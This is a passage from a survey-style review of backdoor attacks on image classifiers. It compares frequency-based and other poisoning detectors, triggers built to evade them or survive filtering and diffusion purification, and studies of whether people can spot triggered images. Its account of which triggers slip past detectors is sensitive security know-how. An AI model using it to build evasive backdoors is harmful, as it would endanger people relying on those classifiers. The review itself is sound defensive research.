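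In one case, tuning reduced detection of the Blend trigger on GTSRB from 96.2% to 45.7%, although the detector still caught every watermark. Zeng and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are too different from each other, but they did not measure the difference. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the results on TSRD, another traffic-sign data set, where tuning the same CIFAR-10 detector improved detection of the Blend trigger. The drop could also be due to chance, because 100 altered images divided evenly among five kinds would include only about 20 blends. In either case, a defender who checked the tuned detector only on patches or watermarks would not notice that it now missed more than half of the blends.

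### Looking at what the model responds to

In *Don't FREAK Out*, Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023) introduced FREAK, which measures which frequencies the model relies on. An image's spectrum alone doesn't show this, because it contains everything in the picture, whether or not the model uses it. Hammoud and colleagues reasoned that a backdoored model should respond to different frequencies when the trigger is present.

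FREAK uses gradients to measure how much the model's score for its predicted class would change if each frequency in an image were slightly stronger or weaker. It keeps the positions of the 5,000 most sensitive frequencies, about a tenth of those in an image 224 pixels wide. It then counts how many fall in each part of the spectrum and compares these counts with the average for 32 clean images. FREAK uses another 128 clean images to measure how large the difference normally is, and it flags an image whose difference would be unusual among them.

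Hammoud and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images for each of seven attacks. (They give the poison rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another.) Four of the attacks change pixels directly, and the other three place their trigger in the image's frequency spectrum. Of those three, CYO, which two of the same researchers had designed, changes frequencies that a network is especially sensitive to. FTrojan, the attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues, changes medium and high frequencies. FIBA mixes the coarse frequencies of another picture into the image.

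| Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CYO | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| FTrojan | 100% | 1.39% |
| FIBA | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| Patch (BadNets) | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 2.34% | 1.95% |

Here the false-positive rate can vary between attacks, because each attack produces a different model and the sensitivities depend on the model.

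The strongest evidence for frequency detectors comes from FTrojan. FREAK caught every image carrying its trigger, although Hammoud and colleagues report that FTrojan's own developers had looked for frequency anomalies and failed to detect it.

FIBA was the hardest of the three to detect, even though it changed the images the most. Judging by the paper's image-quality scores, its average squared change was more than 100 times FTrojan's. Hammoud and colleagues attribute the difficulty to FIBA altering low frequencies, which a clean model also uses. Detection theory predicts the same order for the image spectrum, because an image hides coarse changes better than fine ones. A trigger can apparently also hide among the frequencies the model normally needs.

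FREAK hardly worked on the overlay, and on the warp it was no better than guessing. By contrast, the DCT detector had caught 96% to 100% of images with a cartoon overlay when it was trained and tested on the same data set. The two experiments used different pictures and perhaps different overlays, but the detectors also measure different things. An overlay can leave fine detail in the picture that the model does not use. The warp rearranges existing content, so the model may still rely on much the same frequencies. Hammoud and colleagues do not explain either failure. A defender with access to the model could run both detectors, but would get false alarms from both.

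The threshold setting, α, is the number of standard deviations by which an image's log-likelihood may differ from the clean average. At the default of 1, FREAK would flag about 12% of clean images if the differences between images followed a bell curve, but it flagged between 1.4% and 5.3%. The defender therefore has to measure the false-positive rate rather than calculate it from α. Raising α to 4 lowered the false-positive rate for FIBA from 5.3% to 1.25%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 90% to 65%. For FTrojan, the detection rate stayed at 100%.

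The sensitivities can also guide purification. Hammoud and colleagues removed the most sensitive half of the frequencies from CIFAR-10 images and had a network reconstruct them. This cut FIBA's ASR from 96.5% to 5.6%, with clean accuracy at 87%. JPEG compression left the ASR at about 93%. The ASRs for JPEG and the other standard filters are almost all multiples of one fourteenth, so they may come from only 14 images. FIBA therefore appears to survive ordinary filtering but remain detectable, although detection was tested on ImageNet and filtering on CIFAR-10. The purifier performed much worse on ImageNet.

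### Newer detectors

Some later proposals still use the image spectrum. *LADDER* tentatively suggests measuring how steeply the averaged spectrum falls from coarse to fine detail and treating an unusual slope as a sign of poisoning. A defence described in *3S-Attack* (2025) groups images by their frequency responses, so the defender does not need to know the trigger's shape or the attacker's class.

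Other detectors are called "spectral" but do not analyse image frequencies. Spectral Signatures, for example, analyses the directions in which a network's internal features vary most.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Telltale, which analyzes the frequencies in a model's training loss. Loss measures how wrong the model is about an image. The defender records it for every training image after each pass through the data, which gives a curve for each image. Telltale discards the part of each curve before training settles down, compresses the rest, and computes its Fourier transform, which separates slow changes from rapid ones. It then looks for dense groups of similar curves. A clean data set should form one group, while poisoned images form another because the model learns the backdoor as a separate task.

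On CIFAR-10, Telltale caught 99.9% of images with a patch, 99.8% with a faint overlay, 97.3% with a warp and 97.2% with a trigger that differs in each image. The false-positive rate was between 0.14% and 0.23%. Gao and colleagues report a detection rate of at least 95.5% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.61% across all their experiments, which include sound and text. Telltale's rates are far better than FREAK's on the overlay and the warp. The experiments also include Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a poison rate of only 0.05%. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the poisoned images Telltale misses do not contribute to the backdoor, since the two triggers with the lowest detection rates also had the lowest attack success rates.

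For comparison, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects poisoned images without frequency analysis. It starts with a model trained on the suspect data and a few trusted images of each class. For every training image, it tries to reproduce the model's internal features as a mixture of the features of trusted images with the same label. If a bird image containing a trigger is labeled "airplane", no mixture of features from real airplane images will fully reproduce its features. An image that is merely unusual can also leave a remainder, so SCR looks for a class in which many remainders point in the same direction, and flags the images that lie far along that direction.

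SCR's average detection rate was above 99.5% on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with average false-positive rates below 2%. The twelve attacks included FTrojan, the warp and four clean-label attacks, three of which were tested only on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues left out any configuration with an ASR of 80% or less, which makes detection easier than it would be with weak backdoors. SCR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class. The eight detectors they compared it with do not include Telltale or any detector that judges images by their spectrum, so the published rates do not show which method is best.

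In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten attacks left in the images, the model's features and its weights. Simple patches and overlays left large traces in both features and weights. The warp left small traces in the image but could still leave evidence inside the model, which is a good reason to look there. Their ten measures of change in the image do not include high-frequency content, so we don't know how a spectral trace would compare.

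### What each detector needs

The detectors require different kinds of access, and this often decides which one a defender can use.

| Detector | What it analyses | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| DCT detector (2021) | Spectrum of the image | Thousands of clean images, or a public data set and about 100 clean local images |
| FREAK (2023) | Frequencies to which the model is sensitive | The model and its gradients, and 160 clean images |
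| Telltale (2025) | Loss curves during training | The whole training set and a full training run, but no clean images |
| SCR (2026) | Features inside the trained model | The whole training set, a model trained on it, and 30 clean images per class |

SCR needs 30 trusted images per class, which is 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Telltale and SCR are designed to clean a training set and cannot judge a single unlabelled image submitted to a finished model. FREAK can, if the defender has access to the model's internals. Of these detectors, only the 2021 one works for a defender who can only query the model through an online service, because it needs just the image.

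## Frequency detectors on smooth and surviving triggers

The 2021 detector works because ordinary triggers add fine detail to a picture. So Zeng and colleagues also designed a trigger without fine detail and tested whether they could retrain the detector to find it.

### A trigger with a natural spectrum

The simplest way to make a smooth trigger is to blur an existing pattern. Zeng and colleagues tried five blurred patterns on CIFAR-10, and the average attack success rate was 75.54%. Clean accuracy was 76.29%, down from 85.50% without an attack, a loss the model's owner would probably notice.

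They then searched for a pattern that was both smooth and effective. They began with changes that push a trained classifier towards one class, and filtered out the fine detail at every step. With this trigger in 10% of the training images, the ASR was 97.25% and clean accuracy was 84.54%. The average spectrum of 10,000 triggered images looked like that of natural images.

The ASR reached about 95% within the first pass through the training data, when the network still misclassified more than 70% of the training images. The network may have learned the trigger this quickly partly because the pattern also acts as an adversarial example, since the search for it started from a classifier with no backdoor.

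### What retraining the detector achieved

Zeng and colleagues first retrained the detector on images with a blurred pattern. It then distinguished images with that pattern from clean ones with 95.67% accuracy, but it failed on other blurred patterns and on the optimised trigger. Next, they retrained it for one pass on 20,000 images, half clean and half with the optimised trigger. Its accuracy on the optimised trigger was 82.49%, and it detected an average of 89.37% of images with blurred patterns it had not seen.

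To explain the difference, Zeng and colleagues measured how far each kind of triggered image lay from the clean images in the detector's last layer. Images with the optimised trigger were the closest. A detector trained to separate these from clean images also catches the more distant ones, but a detector trained on an easier pattern can miss the optimised trigger. A defender should therefore train on the least conspicuous smooth trigger available, and can make one by running the same search. But they tested one strong trigger and several weaker ones, so we don't know whether the detector would catch another equally inconspicuous trigger.

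They do not give a false-positive rate for the retrained detector, but their other figures imply one. They report that the detector reduces the overall ASR from 97.25% to 19.72%. It must therefore miss about 19.72/97.25 = 20% of triggered images and detect the other 80%. If half of the test images were clean, as in their other tests, the formula F = 1 + D − 2A gives

F = 1 + 0.797 − 2 × 0.8249 = 0.147

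or about 15%, compared with 2.3% for the original detector on CIFAR-10. In a collection of 10,000 images with 100 triggered ones, the retrained detector would flag about 80 triggered images and 1,460 clean ones, so only one flagged image in 19 would contain the trigger.

Screening the training set as well as the test images reduced the ASR only slightly further, to 18.03%. The detector removes about four fifths of the poisoned training images, but the ones it misses still make up 2% to 3% of the remaining images. By the same arithmetic, a network trained on this set classifies about 89% of the triggered images it receives as the attacker's class.

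The backdoored network recognises the trigger much more reliably than the detector does. It assigns 97% of triggered images to the attacker's class, but only about 2% of clean images from other classes if its errors are evenly spread. As shown earlier, a detector for a known trigger could in principle be as reliable as the network.

### Smooth triggers that survive filters

Two later attacks, LFBA (the low-frequency attack by Qiao and colleagues) and *LADDER* (from largely the same group), combine a natural-looking spectrum with resistance to image processing. Both change only a few low frequencies, and both were tested with 5% of the training set poisoned. The researchers processed triggered CIFAR-10 test images and measured the ASR again.

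*LADDER* also includes DUBA, a 2024 attack meant to be inconspicuous in both the pixels and the spectrum. According to *3S-Attack*, DUBA embeds its trigger with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into patterns of different sizes and positions, and then smooths the trigger with other frequency transforms.

| Processing of test images | LFBA | LADDER | DUBA | Patch (BadNets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
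| None | 99.9% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 98.8% |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 pixels | 98.5% | 95.2% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| Gaussian blur, 5×5 pixels | 97.3% | 94.3% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| JPEG, quality 90% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 11.2% | 97.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50% | 75.9% | 79.8% | 8.8% | 92.6% |
| Average of all eight treatments | 94.1% | 90.2% | 46.3% | 73.3% |

(The averages include treatments not shown here, some of which differ between LFBA and the other three.)

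The blurring was stronger than most defenders could accept. The smaller blur reduced clean accuracy on the LADDER model from 93% to 66%, but the trigger worked on 95% of images. DUBA's average ASR is misleading because the attack fails almost completely after blurring or compression but has an ASR of at least 95% after changes in brightness. Its failure after mild JPEG compression suggests that the backdoor depends on fine detail, despite the smoothing.

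The trigger's position in the spectrum accounts for most of the difference. When Qiao and colleagues let their search use the whole spectrum, the average ASR after processing fell to 9.0%. *LADDER* also reports a simpler experiment with random changes of equal size in three parts of the spectrum. After processing, the smallest of these changes had an average ASR of 82% at low frequencies and 31% at both medium and high frequencies. A low-frequency trigger therefore doesn't need to be optimised to survive a filter.

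Whether a trigger survives also depends on the size of the change it makes. After JPEG compression at 50% quality, both low-frequency triggers did worse than the plainly visible patch. JPEG rounds each coefficient to one of a limited set of values, which can erase a small change even at a low frequency.

### Average spectra are a weak test

The LFBA preprint and *LADDER* both assess the spectrum by eye. In the preprint, Qiao and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 images, found that the clean and triggered averages looked alike, and concluded that frequency inspection could not detect their trigger. *LADDER* reaches the same conclusion from a similar comparison. Neither comparison uses a trained detector, so neither gives a detection rate or false-positive rate. The version of the LFBA paper published in February 2025 extends the tests to vision transformers and again describes the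 trigger as resistant to frequency inspection.

Zeng and colleagues' results show why this evidence is weak. The average spectrum of their smooth trigger also looked natural, but the retrained detector caught about 80% of the images containing it. The strong low-frequency coefficients of natural images can hide a small addition from someone reading a plot of the whole spectrum, but a network trained on thousands of examples may still find it.

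The slope test that *LADDER* proposes as a defence measures each image separately. It fits a line to the image's spectrum on logarithmic scales to find how steeply the strength falls from coarse to fine detail. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average slope was −1.892 for clean images and −1.824 for images with the LADDER trigger. The standard deviation was 0.38 in both groups, so the averages differ by only 0.18 standard deviations.

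If the slopes follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would detect about 7% of images with the LADDER trigger, 13% with a BadNets patch and 18.5% with faint stripes. The slope is a feasible indicator of poisoned data, as *LADDER* calls it, only for large groups of triggered images. The difference of 0.068 is more than five times the statistical uncertainty of an average over 1,000 images. A defender rarely has 1,000 images that all contain the trigger, and mixing them with clean ones shrinks the difference.

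### A trained detector on newer triggers

*3S-Attack* does test a trained detector. Its trigger is not confined to coarse frequencies. The attack selects frequencies important for recognising the attacker's class and moves their strength in other images towards the values in a real image of that class. It changes 1% to 5% of the spectrum and limits how much each pixel may change to prevent visible marks. The ASR was 94% on GTSRB and 97% on Animal-10, a set of animal photographs 128 pixels wide.

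The detector follows Zeng and colleagues' design. It was trained on known trigger patterns, but not on the new trigger.

| Trigger | Detection rate, GTSRB | Detection rate, Animal-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3S-Attack | 1.46% | 0.98% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 6.11% | 4.36% |
| Coarse frequencies of another picture (FIBA) | 99.98% | 98.76% |
| Hidden message, different in each image (ISSBA) | 100% | 99.16% |
| Reduced number of colours (BppAttack) | 98.87% | 99.44% |
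| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 99.08% |

The paper lists 98.54% and 100% for clean images under the same heading. These figures make sense only as the share of clean images that the detector accepted as clean, so the false-positive rates are 1.46% and 0%. On GTSRB, the detector therefore flagged the same share of triggered images as clean ones, which is no better than guessing.

Frequency detectors might still be able to find the trigger. *3S-Attack* reports results at only one threshold, which has a very low false-positive rate. Zeng and colleagues' own detector flagged about 12% of clean images on GTSRB, and a looser threshold might have caught more of the new triggers. Retraining on similar triggers might also help, as it did with the smooth trigger. *3S-Attack* attributes the failure to the difference between its trigger and the training patterns, which retraining would reduce.

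The FIBA result suggests that the detector can catch a low-frequency trigger without retraining. FIBA still had an average ASR of 73% after the filters in *LADDER*. But the two papers used FIBA at very different strengths. On GTSRB, the image-quality scores imply that the average squared change was about 32 times as large in *3S-Attack* as in *LADDER*, so the detection rate of almost 100% may not apply to the weaker version.

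Other kinds of detection can still catch a trigger with an inconspicuous spectrum. Activation clustering, which looks for separate groups in a network's internal responses to one class, detected the 3S trigger on both data sets. For the LADDER trigger, five of six defences that act on the training process or the model reduced the ASR to 25% or less, while the sixth left it at 95%.

### Separate tests of survival and detection

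Combining results from different papers gives a rough answer for three triggers that survived a diffusion-based purifier. The survival rates come from the 2026 tests by Miah and Bi (the patch and the smooth trigger) and by Yu and colleagues (the warp). The detectors scanned unpurified images.

| Trigger | ASR after purification | Detector retrained on the trigger? | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
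|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 100% (ZIP) | No | 90.5% | 2.3% |
| Smooth trigger, CIFAR-10 | 74.8% (ZIP) | Yes | about 80% | about 15% |
| Warp, GTSRB | 56.1% (DataElixir) | No | 6.1% | 1.5% |

The reason a trigger survives seems to affect whether a detector can catch it. The patch seems to have survived because of its size, and its edges still add fine detail to the submitted image. The smooth trigger survives blurring because it has little fine detail, which also makes it harder to detect. In Yu and colleagues' test, the warp survived because DataElixir did not detect it, and the frequency detector also missed it.

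These comparisons are approximate because the patches, warps and smooth patterns may have differed between papers. They also don't show how well a trained detector would perform on an image that a purifier has rebuilt. The latent trigger, which kept an ASR of 78% after DataElixir purified the training set, would be a good test case. The main text of Xiang and colleagues' paper reports no frequency test.

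### Surviving a filter is not surviving added noise

LFBA and LADDER have not been shown to survive regeneration, since blurring and JPEG compression do not rebuild an image. There is also reason to doubt that they would, because random noise can drown out any pattern that is faint enough, even a coarse one that a blur would leave almost intact. The noise bound derived earlier limits the ASR on purified test images according to the trigger's norm.

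*LADDER* gives norms of 0.32 for its own trigger and 1.96 for DUBA on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The image-quality scores for the other two triggers imply norms of about 0.34 for LFBA and 0.91 for 3S-Attack. The table shows the highest ASR that the bound allows when the no-trigger level is 1%.

| Trigger | Norm | Noise σ = 0.1 | Noise σ = 0.25 | Noise σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
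| LADDER | 0.32 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| LFBA | 0.34 | 85% | 16% | 5% |
| 3S-Attack | 0.91 | almost 100% | 91% | 31% |
| DUBA | 1.96 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

A purifier that adds pixel noise with σ = 0.25 would reduce the ASR of LFBA and LADDER to about 15% or less, regardless of how it then removes the noise. Noise therefore defeats these two triggers most easily of the four, even though they survive filters best. An attacker could make them stronger, but that would make them easier to detect.

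The bound does not rule out that DUBA or the 3S trigger would survive, but it does not guarantee it either. It does not apply to a purifier that restores the picture from a blurred copy without adding noise, because the coarse pattern can then pass straight through. It also does not protect a training set, where a network can combine faint evidence from many poisoned images (2,500 in CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 5%).

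### What regeneration does to the spectrum

Diffusion purification adds noise that covers the finest patterns in a photograph first, and the diffusion model then generates new ones. This can remove the part of a trigger that a detector relies on while leaving the part that activates the backdoor.

In the first section's example, a trigger added 10 units of power at both ends of a spectrum that had 961 units at the coarse end and 1 at the fine end. Suppose denoising preserves a fifth of the trigger's strength at the fine end. Power is the square of strength, so 4% of the added power, or 0.4 units, remains. If the denoising model restores the picture's own fine detail to 1 unit, the total is 1.4 units, down from 11. Many clean photographs differ from the average by more than 0.4 units. At the coarse end, almost the whole trigger remains, and a network that learned the coarse part will still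 respond to it.

*LADDER* shows a simpler version of this effect with filters. It compares the spectrum of each processed image with that of the clean original. Gaussian blur disrupted the patch's spectral traces and removed most of the patch's effect. The low-frequency trigger left a clear difference after every treatment and still worked. So a trigger that survives leaves evidence in the spectrum, but this comparison requires the clean original, which a defender does not have.

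Generators also add traces of their own, such as the regular fine patterns that GANs leave when they enlarge a small grid. Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, work on a small grid of numbers and use a decoder to enlarge it, so they plausibly leave similar traces. Such traces would appear in both clean and triggered images.

A detector trained on camera photographs may therefore flag most purified images, whether or not they had a trigger. Something similar happened when Zeng and colleagues moved their detector from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs, and its false-positive rate rose to 63%. To avoid this, the defender should run both the clean and the triggered training images through the same purifier, then measure the false-positive rate on held-out clean images that have also been purified. If only the clean training images are purified, the detector may learn to recognise the purifier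 instead of the trigger.

If DataElixir has replaced only some of the images in a training set, a frequency detector applied afterwards might flag the replacements, which contain traces of the diffusion model, and pass the poisoned images that DataElixir missed.

### Generator traces and the latent trigger

Xiang and colleagues argue that artefacts in generated images make triggers harder to identify. This is plausible for their training sets, because most of the clean images are generated too. In their CIFAR-10 subset, about 80 to 100 of the 4,000 generated images are poisoned. A detector that flagged every generated image would catch all the poisoned ones, but only 2% to 2.5% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

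The same detector could be much more useful after deployment. If the attacker adds the latent trigger to test images the same way as to training images, every triggered image passes through a generator. A service that expects only ordinary photographs, which don't pass through one, could treat generator traces as suspicious without knowing anything about the trigger. The detector would also flag harmless edited or generated pictures, so this would not work for a service that receives many of them.

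If the defender purifies images before running the detector, a diffusion-based purifier can leave generator traces in every image. The detector can then no longer use those traces to distinguish the attacker's images from ordinary photographs.

### Scanning before and after purification

A scan before purification tests whether the submitted image contains something unusual. The image still has all its fine detail and any traces of editing, and the defender can compare it with ordinary photographs. The scan may flag a trigger that the purifier would have removed anyway, but this is still useful because a flagged image may be the first sign that the model has a backdoor.

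A scan after purification tests whether anything unusual remains in the image that the classifier will receive. It needs a detector trained on purified images. A negative result is weak evidence of safety, because the purifier may have removed only the fine detail that the detector can recognise, and the classifier could still respond to the rest of the trigger.

A defender who can run only one scan should therefore scan the submitted image. Real detectors don't make perfect use of the evidence, so scanning the purified image too could help if the purifier reduces irrelevant differences between images more than it weakens the trigger. But running both scans produces more false alarms. If each had a false-positive rate of 5% and their errors were independent, together they would flag almost 10% of clean images.

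The defender should keep the original even if the scan finds nothing. Zeng and colleagues' detector needed examples of a strong smooth trigger before it could recognise similar ones, and a defender may get such examples only after an attack. The defender can then retrain the detector and run it on the stored originals of earlier submissions. If only purified copies remain, the detector has to work without the fine detail that the purifier removed.

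## What people see when they inspect triggered images

In the tests reported in *3S-Attack*, a frequency detector caught only 6% of traffic signs with the WaNet warp. Nguyen and Tran trained 40 people to look for the warp. These viewers caught 61% of the warped signs but also flagged 17% of the unaltered ones, compared with 1.5% for the detector. In later studies, viewers did no better than chance at spotting two newer triggers.

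### Four studies with different tasks

Nguyen and Tran took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. Viewers judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They tested five triggers this way and collected 2,000 answers for each. The fooling rate, which is the share of answers that were wrong, was 28.0% for the warping trigger, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

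Wang and colleagues also recruited 40 people and told them how the attacks work. Each person judged ten triggered and ten clean images per attack. For the visible-object attack, the trigger was a harness that a generative model had added to a photograph of a dog, and the clean images showed dogs wearing real harnesses. The viewers therefore had to tell generated harnesses from real ones.

Xiang and colleagues tested their latent trigger on 20 people, whom they briefed on what triggers typically look like. Each question showed five different images, and the viewer had to pick the poisoned one. The study used 200 of these groups of five for each of three data sets.

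In the fourth study, *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that make programs for detecting AI-generated faces accept a generated face as real. The triggers are features of the face itself, such as rougher skin or a wider smile. They report how often 22 people called each kind of image poisoned, but do not mention briefing the participants.

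| Images and trigger | Viewers | Task | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, warp (2021) | 40, trained | Judge each image | 50% wrong | 28.0% wrong |
| Dogs, added harness (2023) | 40, instructed | Judge each image | 50% wrong | 51.3% wrong |
| Faces, wider smile (2024) | 22 | Mark poisoned images | Same share flagged as for clean images | 13.6% flagged, against 2.3% of clean images |
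| Generated pictures, latent trigger (2026) | 20, briefed | Pick one of five | 80% wrong | 80.2% wrong |

The 28% and the 80% cannot be compared directly, because guessing gives 50% in one task and 80% in the other. Even within one study, the fooling rate on triggered images has no fixed chance level, because it depends on how many images viewers flag. Viewers missed 38.6% of the warped images, which Nguyen and Tran describe as not far from the 50% of random selection. But the viewers flagged only 39% of all the images, and if they had flagged that many at random, they would have missed 61% of the triggered ones. They therefore did much better than chance, and the paper's conclusion that humans cannot detect the warp is too strong.

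### The results on one scale

A standard measure from the psychology of perception puts most of these results on one scale. Suppose that each image looks suspicious to some degree, and that the degrees for clean and triggered images follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(D) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where D is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. A viewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. For the warped signs, D is 61.4% and F is 17.4%, so d′ = 0.29 + 0.94 = 1.23.

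The same model applies to the five-image task if the viewer always picks the most suspicious image. With a d′ of 1.23, the viewer would be right 57% of the time, so the warp's fooling rate would be about 43%, compared with 80% for the latent trigger.

| Trigger | Study | Detection rate | False-positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint stripes (SIG) | Signs, 2021 | 97.3% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | Signs, 2021 | 98.6% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
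| Fake reflection | Signs, 2021 | 97.7% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| Patch | Signs, 2021 | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Warp (WaNet) | Signs, 2021 | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.2 |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | Dogs, 2023 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 4.2 |
| Reduced number of colours | Dogs, 2023 | 86.2% | 29.0% | 1.6 |
| Hidden message | Dogs, 2023 | 66.3% | 34.8% | 0.8 |
| Warp (WaNet) | Dogs, 2023 | 57.7% | 28.5% | 0.8 |
| Added harness | Dogs, 2023 | 41.5% | 44.0% | −0.1 |
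| Latent trigger | Generated pictures, 2026 | n/a | n/a | 0.0 |

The patch is the clearest example of a trigger that can survive purification but that people can spot. ZIP often failed to remove it, and viewers caught 91% of the images that contained it. However, none of the four studies showed people purified images, so the 91% figure applies only to unpurified ones.

The warp was harder to see in the 2023 study than in the 2021 one. It is hard to hide in a traffic sign because viewers know what shape a sign should have, whereas a dog has no such regular outline. In two of the warped images that viewers caught most often, a round sign was not quite round and a straight edge was slightly curved. The 2021 viewers also had the original of every warped sign in the same set of 50, which may have helped them.

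By the same formula, the frequency detector in *3S-Attack* has a d′ of about 0.6 for warped traffic signs. It catches 6% of them at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. At that same rate, viewers with a d′ of 1.23 would catch about 17% of warped images. People therefore seem better at finding this trigger, although the warps shown to people and to the detector may have differed in strength.

Human viewers would still be poor at screening a large collection. If 100 of 10,000 signs were warped, viewers as accurate as those in the 2021 study would flag about 61 warped signs and 1,720 clean ones, so about one in 29 flagged signs would contain the trigger. Half of the images in the study were triggered, and reviewers who rarely see a trigger may pay less attention.

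The face study is too small for this kind of calculation. All its percentages are multiples of 1/44, which would fit each person seeing two images of each kind. In that case, viewers flagged clean faces once in 44 answers, warped faces three times and faces with a wider smile six times. Differences of two to five answers are weak evidence of which of these triggers is easier to see. The results are clearer for the conspicuous triggers, as viewers flagged every faint overlay, 89% of hidden messages and 61% of white squares.

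### How firm the chance-level result is

Xiang and colleagues measured fooling rates of 80.78% on small CIFAR-10 images, 80.43% on ImageNet photographs and 79.45% on pictures of cars. They do not state that everyone judged all 200 groups. If everyone did, each rate rests on 4,000 answers, and its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 4,000) = 0.0063

or about 0.6 percentage points. If the viewers had divided the groups among themselves, there would be only 200 answers and the standard error would be 2.8 points. The published figures suggest the larger number, because all three rates are possible with 4,000 answers and none is possible with 200.

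All three rates are within 1.3 standard errors of 80%. Viewers did best on the cars, but even there the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is 21.8% correct, or a d′ of only 0.08. A reviewer with that d′ who flagged 5% of clean images would catch fewer than 6% of triggered ones.

The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the same 20 people judged the same groups. One observant viewer could also go unnoticed in the average. If one person found 40% of the poisoned images and the other 19 guessed, the fooling rate would be 79%, close to the figure for cars. Individual scores would be useful because a defender could employ such a person.

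Each group contained only one poisoned image, so viewers could not notice the same oddity in several pictures. It is also unclear from the study's description whether the four clean images were generated or photographed. If they were generated, the result applies to a training set full of generated pictures, but not to a service that normally receives photographs.

The accounts of the four studies also don't state the viewing distance, so a reviewer who enlarges an image might notice more or less than these viewers did.

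### The trigger, the label and the odd object

Besides the trigger itself, a reviewer can notice a label that does not match the picture, or a plausible object that is slightly out of place. For example, a stop sign with a yellow square on it and the label "speed limit" has both a visible trigger and a wrong label.

Images poisoned in a clean-label attack have correct labels, so inspectors cannot find them by looking for wrong labels, but the trigger can still be visible. Viewers in the 2021 study caught 97% of the faint stripes, which were designed for clean-label poisoning. They could not find the latent trigger, which is also used with correctly labeled images.

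Visible-object attacks instead use a trigger that looks innocent. In Wang and colleagues' study, viewers flagged 44.0% of the real harnesses and 41.5% of the added ones, so they could not tell the two apart. They would presumably have been right almost every time if asked whether the dog wore a harness. A reviewer who knew from another source that harnesses were the trigger could find the images easily.

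The poisoned images in this attack still carry wrong labels, because Wang and colleagues relabelled them. Their dog data set has 1,300 training images for each of 15 breeds, and the attacker's class was "Maltese dog". With 5% of the training set poisoned and the images drawn evenly from all breeds, about 910 pictures of other breeds would carry that label, making up 41% of the images in the class. A reviewer who knows the breed and looks through the class would soon notice the problem. The user study did not test this, because its viewers judged whether pictures were poisoned, not whether their labels were correct.

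Whether the object looks odd depends on the rest of the picture. Wang and colleagues used a language model to suggest objects that suit a data set, and an image-understanding model to reject unconvincing results. When they added a food bag to photographs of dogs, fewer than 1% of the results passed the check. In a data set with both animals and vehicles, they concede that a red flower may look unrealistic on some of the vehicles, and that a collar makes sense only on the animals. The study with viewers used only the harness on dogs, which is a very natural combination.

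An object that looks normal in one image can be suspicious when it appears in many images of the same class, such as a red flower in hundreds of dog pictures. A reviewer could find this pattern by counting how often each object appears with each label. Neither this count nor the label check is possible after deployment.

### Why flaws in generated images can hide a trigger

Xiang and colleagues argue that flaws help to hide the trigger, but they did not show viewers the same trigger with and without those flaws. The idea is sound in principle, because a slightly wrong image does not stand out if many clean images also look slightly wrong.

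Suppose a trigger makes a photograph look two standard deviations more suspicious, so d′ is 2. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a reviewer catches 64% of triggered images. Now suppose the images are generated and the trigger is just as strong, but random flaws add variation with a standard deviation 1.5 times the original. The total standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 1.5²) = 1.8, so d′ falls to 1.1 and the reviewer catches only 30% of triggered images at the same false-positive rate.

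Flaws in generated images can hide a trigger only if the trigger resembles them. Han and colleagues added their comparison triggers to generated faces, and viewers still flagged all the overlays and most of the hidden messages. A translucent cartoon laid over a face does not look like a generator's mistake. The latent trigger is harder to recognize because any visible trace of it is likely to look like the odd textures or misshapen details that clean generated images also have.

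People may also become suspicious of real photographs once they know what generators can do. This could explain why viewers in the 2023 study called 44% of the genuine harness pictures poisoned, but only 1.8% of the clean pictures shown with the overlay attack.

### Comparing an image with its clean original

A defender who has the clean original can easily find even a very faint trigger by subtracting one image from the other and multiplying the difference until it is visible. A change of 8 grey levels out of 255 is hard to notice in a photograph, but amplified 16 times it becomes 128 levels, or half the range from black to white. Nguyen and Tran print such difference maps, amplified by a factor of two, for their own trigger and several older ones. Placing the two versions side by side, or switching between them on a screen, can also reveal a warp because the edges appear to move.

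Defenders seldom have the original image, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody compares poisoned images directly with clean ones during a real attack. If the attacker altered a public data set, the defender may be able to get another copy, but then a program can find every difference between the files, so nobody needs to look at the images.

An image with the latent trigger may have no clean original to compare it with. A clean version would exist only if someone reran the generator with the same random noise and without the trigger. The photograph the generator started from is no substitute, because a generated variation differs from it in many places even without the trigger.

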